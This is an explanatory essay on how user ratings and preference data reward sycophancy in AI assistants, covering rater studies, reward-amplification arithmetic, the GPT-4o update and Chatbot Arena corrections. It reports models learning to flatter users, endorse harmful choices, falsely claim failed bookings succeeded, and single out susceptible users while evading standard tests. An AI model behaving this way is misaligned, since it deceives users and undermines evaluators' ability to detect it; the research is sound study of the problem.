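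These percentages can be converted to the same scale as the other rewards. If the two responses in a pair were unrelated, only the preferred one would validate the user in 0.38 × 0.67, or 25.5%, of the advice pairs, and only the rejected one in 0.33 × 0.62, or 20.5%. The natural log of the ratio of these two shares gives an implied reward of 0.22 for validation. Responses to the same question are probably similar, though, in which case fewer pairs would differ in validation and the same five-point gap would imply a higher reward.

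So raters favored a comforting, tentative manner but not the acceptance of a bad premise, which is arguably more harmful. They may not have liked it, or they may not have noticed it, since a rater can easily miss a bad premise that the assistant also missed.

The advice figures reveal little about who was rating because they pool questions from the PRISM, LMSys and UltraFeedback collections. In an earlier version of the work, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), about two-thirds of the questions came from PRISM and 7% from UltraFeedback, where an AI did the rating.

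### Separating justified agreement from unjustified agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) built an AI grader to account for the fact that agreement is often correct. The grader first finds the claims in the user's message and classifies each as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or unverifiable because it concerns the user's own experience. It then rates the response on a seven-point scale of agreeability: strong challenge (0), soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission of relevant concerns, implicit validation and explicit validation (6).

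Suppose the user in the sock business example claims that the plan will make money, which is false on the plan's own figures. A response that explains the losses would score 0 or 1. One that drafts a launch schedule without mentioning them would score around 4 or 5, and one that calls the plan a winner would score 6. The grader would also flag the last two for inappropriate agreement, because they fail to challenge a claim that needs correcting. It has a separate flag for inappropriate pushback, which means strongly challenging a valid claim.

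The researchers checked the grader's inappropriate-agreement flag against the judgments of three of the paper's authors on 299 responses. It matched their majority view 92% of the time. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged the response and the majority did not, so it tends to overcount inappropriate agreement.

The researchers ran the grader on HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators in five countries chose among four responses at a time. (Three of the nine researchers had also helped create Community Alignment.) They sampled up to 50,000 examples per dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. For Community Alignment, they compared the chosen response with each of the other three.

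Their main measure is how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The last two columns of this table leave out the ties.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap in points | Wins among decided pairs | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 58.8% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 58.9% | 0.36 |
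| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52.5% | 0.10 |

A reward model can't learn the value of agreeableness from two equally agreeable responses, so these ties are worth removing. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won 58.8% of the remaining comparisons (35.5 of every 60.4), and the log-odds is ln(35.5/24.9), or 0.35. Chatbot Arena has a smaller gap than HH-RLHF only because it has more ties. When one response was more agreeable, the two groups of raters favored it equally.

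Both figures are close to 0.41, the reward for the sock business compliment under an invented 60-to-40 split. Starting from even odds, an assistant trained with β = 0.1 would give the more agreeable response about 97% of the time at a reward of 0.35 and about 73% at 0.10. This assumes that raters responded only to agreeableness, but in real pairs the more agreeable response may also have been clearer, longer or more useful.

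The samples are large enough that chance is a minor concern, but the grader's reliability is a bigger one. Two other AI models regraded many of the same comparisons, and any two of the three graders agreed on which response was more agreeable, or that they tied, in only 54% to 61% of the two-response comparisons. Random mistakes in ordering the responses pull the results toward an even split, so the true rewards may be higher than the table shows.

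The contrast between datasets also depends on the grader. The log-odds calculated from Claude 4.5 Sonnet's shares are 0.25 for HH-RLHF, 0.43 for Chatbot Arena and 0.06 for Community Alignment. With Gemini 3.1 Pro they are 0.35, 0.39 and 0.24. Community Alignment is lowest with both graders, but its raters favored agreeable responses about a quarter as much as HH-RLHF's raters did when Claude was the grader, and about two-thirds as much when Gemini was.

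### When the user is wrong

The overall figures mix cases where the user deserved agreement with cases where they didn't, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues split the comparisons by whether the claim was valid and what it was about. This table gives the gap, in points, for some of the groups.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
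| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in all three datasets tended to favor agreement with valid claims. They differed most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. For these claims, Arena's voters strongly preferred the more agreeable response, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The annotators also preferred less agreeable responses when users made unsupported claims about themselves (−7.7).

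Some of these groups may be small, since the researchers reported any group with more than 100 comparisons. With about 100 comparisons, a gap has a margin of error of roughly ±14 points, so the −2.3 and +3.4 gaps could easily be due to chance. The +23.4 gap is harder to explain that way.

The grader's two flags test the point more directly. A comparison is informative here only if exactly one of the two responses made the mistake.

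| Dataset | Only preferred response wrongly agreed | Only the other did | Log-odds | Only preferred response wrongly pushed back | Only the other did | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | +0.32 | 5.9% | 8.5% | −0.37 |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | +0.21 | 2.2% | 6.3% | −1.05 |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | +0.02 | 1.1% | 1.7% | −0.44 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasize that the differences for wrongful agreement are small: 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They are small mainly because the two responses got the same verdict in at least 80% of comparisons. When the verdicts differed, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers favored the wrongly agreeing response almost as much as they favored agreeable responses in general (0.32 against 0.35). Training could magnify a preference of that size, no matter how rare such pairs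 are.

Raters also disliked responses that wrongly contradicted them or someone else, and a person doesn't have to be vain to reject a false correction. If those responses were also the less agreeable ones in their pairs, these pairs account for 4.1 of the 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena's overall gap and about 2.5 of the 10.6 in HH-RLHF's. On the same assumption, wrongful agreement accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the gap in each dataset. A good deal of the apparent preference for agreement in these two datasets is therefore a reasonable dislike of bad corrections.

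Community Alignment's annotators did best. They penalized responses that wrongly pushed back without rewarding those that wrongly agreed, which is what a company would want from its raters.

Often, though, raters had no honest response to choose. In a large sample from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the grader flagged 42% of all responses for inappropriate agreement. Only about 17% of comparisons had exactly one flagged response, so both responses must have been flagged in roughly a third of them. (The other two graders flagged 31% and 32% of responses.) Choosing different raters can't help when both responses are at fault, because either pick reinforces a response that agreed when it shouldn't have.

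### Does the rater's position explain the contrast?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena's raters as real users, HH-RLHF's as crowdworkers in a simulated user role, and Community Alignment's as annotators sampled across countries. The gaps for invalid moral claims are +23.4, +3.4 and −2.3, respectively. Raters seem to have favored agreement less the further they were from judging their own conversations, as research on the target-observer gap would predict.

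The Meta paper describes HH-RLHF's crowdworkers as choosing "as if they had written the requests", but according to the original account by Bai and colleagues, they had written them. The workers were therefore rating replies addressed to them, just as Chatbot Arena's visitors were, so the 20-point difference between the two groups must have some other cause.

With that correction, a simpler version of the idea fits the overall figures quite well. The two datasets from addressed users have log-odds of 0.35 and 0.36, and Community Alignment has 0.10. But it isn't clear that Community Alignment's annotators were onlookers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. At most one person in each group can have written the prompt, so the rest were responding to someone else's words.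 But annotators also chose a response at every turn, and any who wrote the later messages would have been addressed users by then.

The datasets also differ in many other ways, including who did the rating. Arena's voters chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, while HH-RLHF's workers were paid. Language and nationality don't seem to explain Community Alignment's low figure. Its gap was +0.7 in the English part, and its gap for valid factual claims was +3.4 among annotators in the United States, far below the roughly 14 points in the other two datasets. But the American annotators favored agreement with invalid factual claims (+10.1) and with invalid claims about the user's own actions or work (+7.0). These results are uncertain because they come from only 375 and 186 comparisons, with three comparisons for every choice, but they still make it risky to assume that Community Alignment's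 annotators generally resist unjustified agreement.

The prompts differ too. In Community Alignment, 37% of the examples involve the user's view of themselves, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena has the most users who signal that they don't want to hear disagreement, and raters tend to favor agreement more with such users. Grouping the comparisons by whether the user's claim is valid and how open the user is to criticism removes some of this difference. Community Alignment still has the lowest gap in six of the eight groups for which Bhattacharjee and colleagues list figures from every dataset, so the mix of prompts is probably not the whole explanation. For valid claims from open-minded users, for instance, the gap is +3.2 in Community Alignment, compared with +13.4 in Chatbot Arena and +13.9 in HH-RLHF.

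In one of the two exceptions, Arena's voters slightly preferred the less agreeable response (−3.5) when a user made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism. This is encouraging because, if the voters were the users who had asked for criticism, some of them seem to have wanted it.

A harder problem is that the datasets' responses came from different sources. Arena usually pairs two different models. Community Alignment uses responses sampled to differ from one another, because its purpose was to learn about people's values. When responses differ in many ways, raters' choices depend more on differences other than agreement, so a preference for agreement is harder to detect.

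Suppose the sock business compliment adds 0.41 to the log-odds that raters choose a response, so the flattering response wins 60% of the time when nothing else differs. Now suppose the two responses also give different advice, and the better advice adds 2 to the log-odds. If the flattering response has the better advice in half the pairs, it wins 92% of those and 17% of the rest, which averages 54%. The measured log-odds falls to 0.17, although the raters like the compliment as much as before. This effect could partly explain Community Alignment's low figure.

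Someone reading four responses may skim and choose on different grounds than someone comparing two, although the Bradley-Terry approach assumes that the odds between any two options stay the same however many others are available. Community Alignment's annotators also wrote reasons for 44% of the comparisons. Having to give a reason may lead people to think more carefully and discount flattery, as Chan and Sengupta's unhurried participants did. If the written reasons made the difference, a company could get the same benefit while still having its users do the rating.

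The rater's personal stake may also matter. As the stakes of a conversation rose from low to high, the gap in Chatbot Arena grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Arena's visitors sometimes bring real problems, and they may want reassurance most when those problems are serious. A crowdworker asking about an invented illness doesn't need reassurance and can more easily prefer the blunt answer. This would fit the idea that people reward flattery because they want to think well of themselves. But nobody has checked which Arena questions were real, and visitors ask many just to test the models.

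The datasets differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to estimate the target-observer gap. The comparison does show that, in two quite different settings, users rating responses addressed to them rewarded agreeable responses by about 0.35 when the responses differed in agreeableness.

### Do raters generally prefer flattery?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results "weaken the simple causal story" in which models learn to flatter because annotators generally prefer agreement. They propose instead that only some combinations of claims, users and instructions reward unjustified agreement. They attribute the contrast between datasets partly to how each one was collected, including who the raters were and what judgment they were making. In other experiments, they found pressure toward agreement in the instructions given to AI judges.

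The evidence supports the first part of that conclusion. Ties were common, much of the preference for agreement was for justified agreement, and the raters in one large dataset showed hardly any preference for unjustified agreement. But the raters in the other two datasets did reward unjustified agreement when the responses differed. The researchers also point out that justified agreement can cause problems. A reward model trained on many valid claims may learn to reward agreement even when the claims are false.

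Training on a preference dataset may make a model more sycophantic even if the dataset doesn't favor agreement with the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model that became more sycophantic after training on pairs of responses generated by two other models. In those pairs, the chosen responses agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%).

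The Meta study also measures agreement more than flattery. Its scale records how a response treats the user's claim, so a compliment that leaves the criticism intact may not change the score. The grader could well rate the two responses to the sock business plan as a tie, even if every user picked the one with the compliment. The validation measure in *ELEPHANT* comes closer to capturing such compliments, and raters did prefer validating responses, but the measure covers comfort as well as praise. To find out how much raters reward praise alone, someone would have to grade the same pairs for unearned compliments, holding the criticism fixed.

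## What training on users' own ratings does to a model

In the preference data, agreeable responses received an extra reward of about 0.36 log-odds from Chatbot Arena's voters and 0.10 from Community Alignment's annotators. Neither figure looks large, but how much such a reward changes an assistant depends on how strongly training optimizes for reward and how often the assistant gave agreeable responses before training.

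### How a small bias grows

In the sock business example, the assistant started out equally likely to give either response. Suppose instead that 10% of its responses flatter the user. If β again sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible result of training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Dividing the probability of flattery by the probability of a plain response cancels the rescaling and leaves

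odds of flattery after training = odds before training × exp(g/β)

where g is the extra reward for flattery. The starting odds here are 1 to 9.

| Extra reward g | Flattery after training, β = 1 | Flattery after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11% | 23% |
| 0.36 | 14% | 80% |

With β = 0.1, the smaller reward multiplies the odds by 2.7 and the larger one by 37. The effect can also build up over several rounds of training. If a company uses the assistant that flatters 23% of the time as its new starting model and trains it again on the same kind of ratings, it will flatter 45% of the time, because the penalty only discourages drift from the latest starting model.

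The calculation treats g as the effect of flattery itself, although part of the 0.36 may be a reward for clearer or more useful answers.

It also sorts responses into two kinds and gives every response of a kind the same reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes rewards that vary, and shows that under strong pressure a few top-scoring responses can matter more than the average. Suppose every plain response scores 0. Half of the flattering responses are charming and score 0.2, and the other half are clumsy and score −0.3, so flattery scores slightly worse than plain speech on average. With β = 1, training makes flattery slightly rarer. With the stronger pressure of β = 0.1, training raises it from 10% to 29%, nearly all of it the charming kind. A company that checked only the average scores would not expect this increase.

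Finally, the formula assumes that the reward model has learned raters' preferences perfectly and that training reaches its optimum, so the 80% is better read as a sign of the direction of change than as a forecast.

The starting rate of sycophancy also matters because this kind of training amplifies it, so if a model almost never endorses false claims, there is little to amplify. Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy across the stages of training, including how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects.

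Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward scores predict how selecting high-scoring responses changes sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model produce several responses per question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from a larger batch made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less sycophantic where correcting responses had.

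Pressure for reward would have made the answers to most of these questions more accurate, so it isn't harmful in itself. But after full reinforcement learning, the model was more sycophantic across the whole set of questions than it had been before. The reward gaps may have been larger on the questions where agreement was rewarded, or the highest-scoring responses may have tended to agree with the user even where agreement didn't score higher on average.

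### When only some users reward it

The formula applies to each kind of user separately, provided the model can tell them apart. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using models that are now old and small. They trained Llama-3-8B and a few others on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. The settings were therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice about decisions, and political questions.

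Within a few rounds of training, the models learned to please some users by endorsing choices that would harm them and by reporting that failed bookings had gone through. When only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded such behavior, the model learned to recognize those users from their background information and behaved properly with everyone else.

A hypothetical example shows how easily a company could miss this. Suppose 2% of users give flattery an extra reward of 0.36, while the other 98% penalize it by the same amount. After training with β = 0.1, an assistant that used to flatter all users 10% of the time would flatter the first group 80% of the time and the second 0.3% of the time. Its overall rate would fall from 10% to about 2%, so a test that averages over all users would show a large improvement.

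Williams and colleagues found that standard sycophancy tests often barely detected the change in their models. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to change the behavior. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips.

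The researchers used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behavior. The experiment is evidence about how training on such ratings changes a model, but it doesn't measure how many real people would give them.

### A trial on real users

Meta's researchers did run a trial on real users, using the heart reactions described earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight training gave to a predicted heart, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The researchers then randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

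| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users rarely press the heart, so the 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. The safety scores of both trained versions also fell. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

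The trial shows how training turns a pattern in users' ratings into model behavior, though the researchers didn't measure sycophancy, which is different from a cheerful tone. People tend to press the heart when a conversation has gone well and is ending, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The goodbye probably wasn't what pleased them, but the reward model learned the association. The version with the most weight on hearts began closing conversations that the user hadn't finished, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

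The same danger applies to compliments. If satisfied users happen to receive more of them, a reward model may learn to favor compliments even if they didn't cause the satisfaction. It would have few other signals to use, since Meta's reward model was poor at telling accurate responses from inaccurate ones.

These results also allow a rough check of the formula. If the weight on hearts simply scaled the reward, the rise to 2.0% at a weight of 0.1 would imply about 14% at 0.3, but the actual figure was 2.8%. Training probably stopped well short of its optimum, or the rewards for helpfulness and safety limited the increase in goodbyes.

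### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two accounts, that the model had begun to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full return to the earlier version, which took about a day.

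Some of what happened is known from OpenAI's account of its own actions. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI is less sure about the cause. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, on May 2, it gave a more hedged "early assessment" that each change may have contributed, and that together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings can favor agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

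OpenAI could have settled the matter by training the same update again without the thumbs data and comparing the two models. Neither account mentions such a test, so the episode is weaker evidence about user ratings than people often assume, although the suspected mechanism is plausible.

A simple calculation shows how weakening one signal could have had such an effect. Suppose flattery starts at 10%, β = 0.1, the main signal lowers the reward for flattery by 0.3, and the thumbs data raise it by 0.5. With all the weight on the main signal, flattery falls to about 0.6%. Moving 30% of the weight to the thumbs data gives a net reward of −0.06, and flattery still falls, to about 6%. An even split is only a modest further change to the training recipe, but it makes the net reward positive, at +0.10, and flattery rises to 23%.

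OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the launch, but none of those it used to decide on launches specifically tracked sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so if users' ratings had taught the model to flatter, the trial shared much of the same bias.

Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good numbers and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It now says it will block a launch over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

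LaMontagne recalls in *AI Sycophancy* that the full release drew a backlash despite the good trial results. One possible explanation is that a single warm response can pass for kindness, but the pattern becomes obvious after a week of them. Campbell and Kirmani's customers similarly stopped trusting the salesperson once the motive was obvious. Some critics were presumably also reading other people's conversations, which would make them observers. OpenAI doesn't break down the complaints in a way that would separate these explanations.

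### Models tuned to win votes

A company can also let users' preferences shape a model without training on them, by making many versions and releasing the one that gets the most votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, luck would have made the winner's score about two standard errors too high. Picking the winner would have selected for charm if the variants differed in it.

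Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the site, then called LMArena. When the official version came out, users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the site that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized "to optimize for human preference".

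Training on Arena data also improves a model's results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a controlled experiment in which raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test drawn from the same kind of prompts. Practice on similar questions could account for much of that gain, so it doesn't measure how much the model had learned to please.

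### Correcting the rankings for style

The site's organizers had already begun to correct for presentation in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length as the only one, it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB + γz)))

where sA and sB are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and γ is how much voters reward length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) give a z of about 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33. The fitted strengths then estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. Length mattered much more than headings, bold type or lists. Correcting for all of these lowered GPT-4o-mini in the ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder reports that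 the same correction moved the experimental Llama 4 from second place to fifth.

LMArena (now Arena) added terms for emoji and tone in April 2025, according to the dates on its blog. A language model sorted the tone of each response into five levels, from very negative to very positive. Arena found that very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.36 for agreeableness. In the corrected ranking, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 dropped and Claude 3.7 rose. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, so voters seem to like expressiveness as well as warmth. Arena thinks the preference for very negative responses reflects users who ask the chatbot to make fun of them.

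These corrections rely on votes people cast in ordinary use, not on an experiment that varied only tone. If the better models also tend to be more cheerful, correcting for cheerfulness lowers their scores too much. The correction also misses calm sycophancy. A response that soberly agrees that the sock business will make money counts as neutral, and a compliment to the user counts only to the extent that it makes the overall tone warmer.

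The correction also leaves the votes unchanged, so a company that trains on them would have to add similar terms to its reward model, then leave those terms out when scoring responses.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that when Arena opened a ranking for AI search in August 2025, it found that voters responded to style differently there and went back to the plain formula while it studied why. In May 2026, Arena corrected for two more biases in votes it collects during ordinary chats. Voters favored the response on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also includes a correction for style in the method for a rival ranking.

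### How companies use ratings and votes now

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, from April 2026, requires a company that offers a model on the site before its public release to confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one tested. This closes the gap that Meta exploited with its experimental version. Companies may still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately, and choose the one that voters like best. Arena also gives them conversations from those tests to help them improve their models.

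Votes remain useful as training data, usually in combination with other signals. Arena trained image models on five million of its own votes combined with scores from written criteria, and one of the models reached second place in Arena's live ranking. OpenAI and Meta also combined ratings with other signals. Written criteria can counter voters' preference for flattery, but only if they cover flattery and are given enough weight.

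Arena has also started to rely less on votes when ranking AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering. Its agent ranking, which opened in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the files an agent produces or have to repeat a request. A compliment is probably less likely to persuade a user to download a file than to vote for the agent.

Much less is public about how the largest companies weigh their users' ratings today. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction but didn't say how it would measure this. Raphaël Raux, who studies sycophancy at MIT, told LaMontagne in 2026 that developers are not very transparent about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help. Outsiders can test how sycophantic a released model is, but they can't tell how much of its sycophancy came from users' ratings.

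## Giving the rating to someone other than the addressed user

If users' ratings teach assistants to flatter, a company could get ratings from another source, and it has four main options. An independent reader judges the exchange as an outsider. A role-playing rater reads the same exchange but imagines having written the prompt. A domain expert is an outsider who knows the subject, such as an accountant reading the sock business plan. An automated judge is a language model that scores responses, often using a written list of criteria called a rubric.

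The table shows how each option affects the four explanations for the target-observer gap. Three describe biases. The fourth is that targets know more about themselves, and a company that removes that knowledge from its ratings loses useful information.

| Rater | Wish to think well of oneself | Liking returned for liking | Mental load | Better self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reader | Removed | Removed | Lower if the reader has time | Lost |
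| Role-playing rater | May return through imagination | May return through imagination | Lower if the rater has time | Lost, and perhaps replaced by guesses |
| Domain expert | Removed | Removed | Lower if the expert has time | Partly replaced by knowledge of the field |
| Automated judge | No direct effect, but training data may have passed it on | No direct effect, but training data may have passed it on | Doesn't apply | Lost unless the judge receives the user's history |

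Flattery may still earn some reward even where an entry is marked "removed". Onlookers in Cavazza's experiments gave higher average ratings to speakers who praised someone else.

### Readers who share the user's opinion

Raters may also reward agreement simply because they hold the same opinion, which none of the four explanations covers. A user who believes a false claim will tend to prefer the response that endorses it, because that response looks correct. A stranger who believes the claim would tend to prefer it for the same reason, which doesn't involve vanity.

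How much third-party rating reduces the reward for agreement depends on how often raters and users hold the same opinion. Suppose raters choose the response that agrees with the user 70% of the time when they share the user's opinion and 30% of the time when they don't. If users rate the responses themselves, rater and user always have the same opinion, so the reward for agreement is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the raters are instead strangers from the same population as the users, the reward depends on how divided that population is. When it is evenly split, half the strangers share the user's opinion, so raters choose the agreeing response half the time and the reward is zero. When 90% of the population holds one opinion, a random stranger shares the user's opinion 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Raters then choose the agreeing response 63% of the time, and the reward is still 0.52.

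So independent readers would reduce sycophancy most on divisive questions and least on popular misconceptions. A company could choose raters so that half share the user's opinion, which would cancel the reward for agreement in this example. But the other half would also mark down agreement with users who are right, so the company would still need raters who know the answer.

### Are people wiser about other people's problems?

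Independent readers might also be better judges because the problem isn't theirs. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) tested whether people reason more wisely about other people's conflicts than about their own. They named the effect after King Solomon, who gave others excellent advice but managed his own life badly.

In the first experiment, 104 students in relationships imagined either that their own partner had admitted being unfaithful or that their best friend's partner had. They answered questions about how much they wanted more information, valued a compromise and considered the other people's perspectives. They also described how the relationship might develop, and judges counted the different outcomes. Students who thought about their friend scored about one standard deviation higher on a combined scale of wise reasoning than those who thought about themselves.

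Later studies have found the same effect, but smaller. *The Wisdom in Virtue* (2017) reports it in two studies with 623 participants, and Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon’s Paradox*, found it among 399. Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, pooled 20 samples from six papers and found an average difference of 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.42. This is about the same as flattery's average effect in Gordon's pooled studies. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, the average was 0.48 in samples of under 100 people and 0.22 in larger ones. This pattern can arise when small studies are published only if they find an effect, but the analysis included too few papers to test for that.

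*Awe and Wise Reasoning* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 1,168 people. On a five-point scale, Americans scored 0.16 points higher for a friend's conflict than for their own in the first study and 0.25 points higher in the second. Chinese participants scored only 0.05 and 0.03 points higher. In the third study, which had only Chinese participants, the difference appeared among those who had just recalled an awe-inspiring experience but not among those who had recalled an ordinary one. The contrast between countries is uncertain, since it wasn't statistically significant in the first study, but it is worth checking because AI companies hire raters in many countries and can't assume that distance helps all of them equally.

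These studies are relevant to feedback because a sycophantic response to someone in a quarrel typically ignores the other person's side. A rater who is thinking about that side should be less impressed by the response. But nobody in the experiments received a compliment or rated advice, and the other person was a close friend, not a stranger. Much of the newer work also measured how useful people thought various strategies would be, and people may recommend a strategy they wouldn't follow.

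The study of emotional support by Chi and colleagues tests outsiders on actual AI responses, with less encouraging results. Its 94 lay readers had no stake in the Reddit posts and were given a description of each behavior to look for, but they caught only 60% of the endorsements. (There were only 30 to find, so their true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.) Individual readers hardly agreed with one another about endorsement, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

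### Imagining oneself as the user

Companies have a sensible reason to ask raters to role-play as the user, since doing so may make them think harder about what the user needs. But raters may also imagine the pleasure of being complimented. In experiments on quarrels by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, role-playing raters favored the sycophantic AI about as much as the users it addressed did.

The second experiment by Grossmann and Kross included a condition that closely resembles role-play. The 120 students imagined the infidelity happening to themselves or to a friend. Half of each group thought about it in the first person, which for the friend's conflict meant putting themselves in the friend's shoes and using "I" and "me". The other half used a name and "he" or "she", even when thinking about themselves. Frank and MacDonald (2018) reanalyzed the data and reproduced the main result with help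 from the original researchers. The averages on the combined scale were roughly as follows.

| Whose conflict | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| One's own | −0.58 | 0.15 |
| A friend's | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Students who imagined themselves in the friend's place did much better than students who thought about their own conflict in the first person, and not reliably worse than those who thought about the friend from an outside perspective. On this evidence, imagining someone else's trouble doesn't have the same effect as having it.

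The third experiment provides some contrary evidence. When 469 adults thought about a betrayal, those who imagined themselves in the other person's place reasoned less wisely than those who thought in the third person. The difference was clear among people aged 20 to 40 but not among those aged 60 to 80. So role-play probably restores some of the user's bias, though how much may depend on the task and the rater.

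A company can avoid much of this risk by changing the instruction to "Which response would help this person more?" This directs the rater's attention to the user's needs without asking the rater to imagine being the user.

The same idea suggests a way to keep users as raters. Thinking about their own conflict in the third person raised students' scores to about the level of students thinking about a friend's conflict, and it greatly reduced the difference in the third experiment. A feedback form could ask the author of the sock business plan which response they would want a friend with the same plan to receive. This question would be easy to add and would still draw on what only the user knows. However, the experiments didn't test how people judge flattery, so the wording would need its own trial.

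### What a stranger doesn't know

Outsiders often misread what a writer feels, and they may misread what a user wants too. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, 123 Americans submitted 729 of their own social media posts and marked which of 27 emotions each expressed, or that it was neutral. Six strangers then labeled every post. Three matched the writer in age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of those respects. Agreement between the strangers' labels and the writers' own was low to moderate, with a kappa between 0 and 0.45.

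Matching helped only slightly. Averaged across the emotions, matched strangers identified 29% of what the writers reported, and unmatched strangers identified 24%. Language models identified 50%, with about the same share of false labels as the people.

Emotions in a short post are probably harder to read than aims in a prompt, because a prompt usually says what the user wants. A contractor can see that the author of the sock business plan wants an opinion on it, but not whether the author is about to sign a lease or wrote the plan for a class and wants help with the prose. The loss is likely to be greatest when people are upset and say little about what would help, and sycophancy can also do harm in those conversations.

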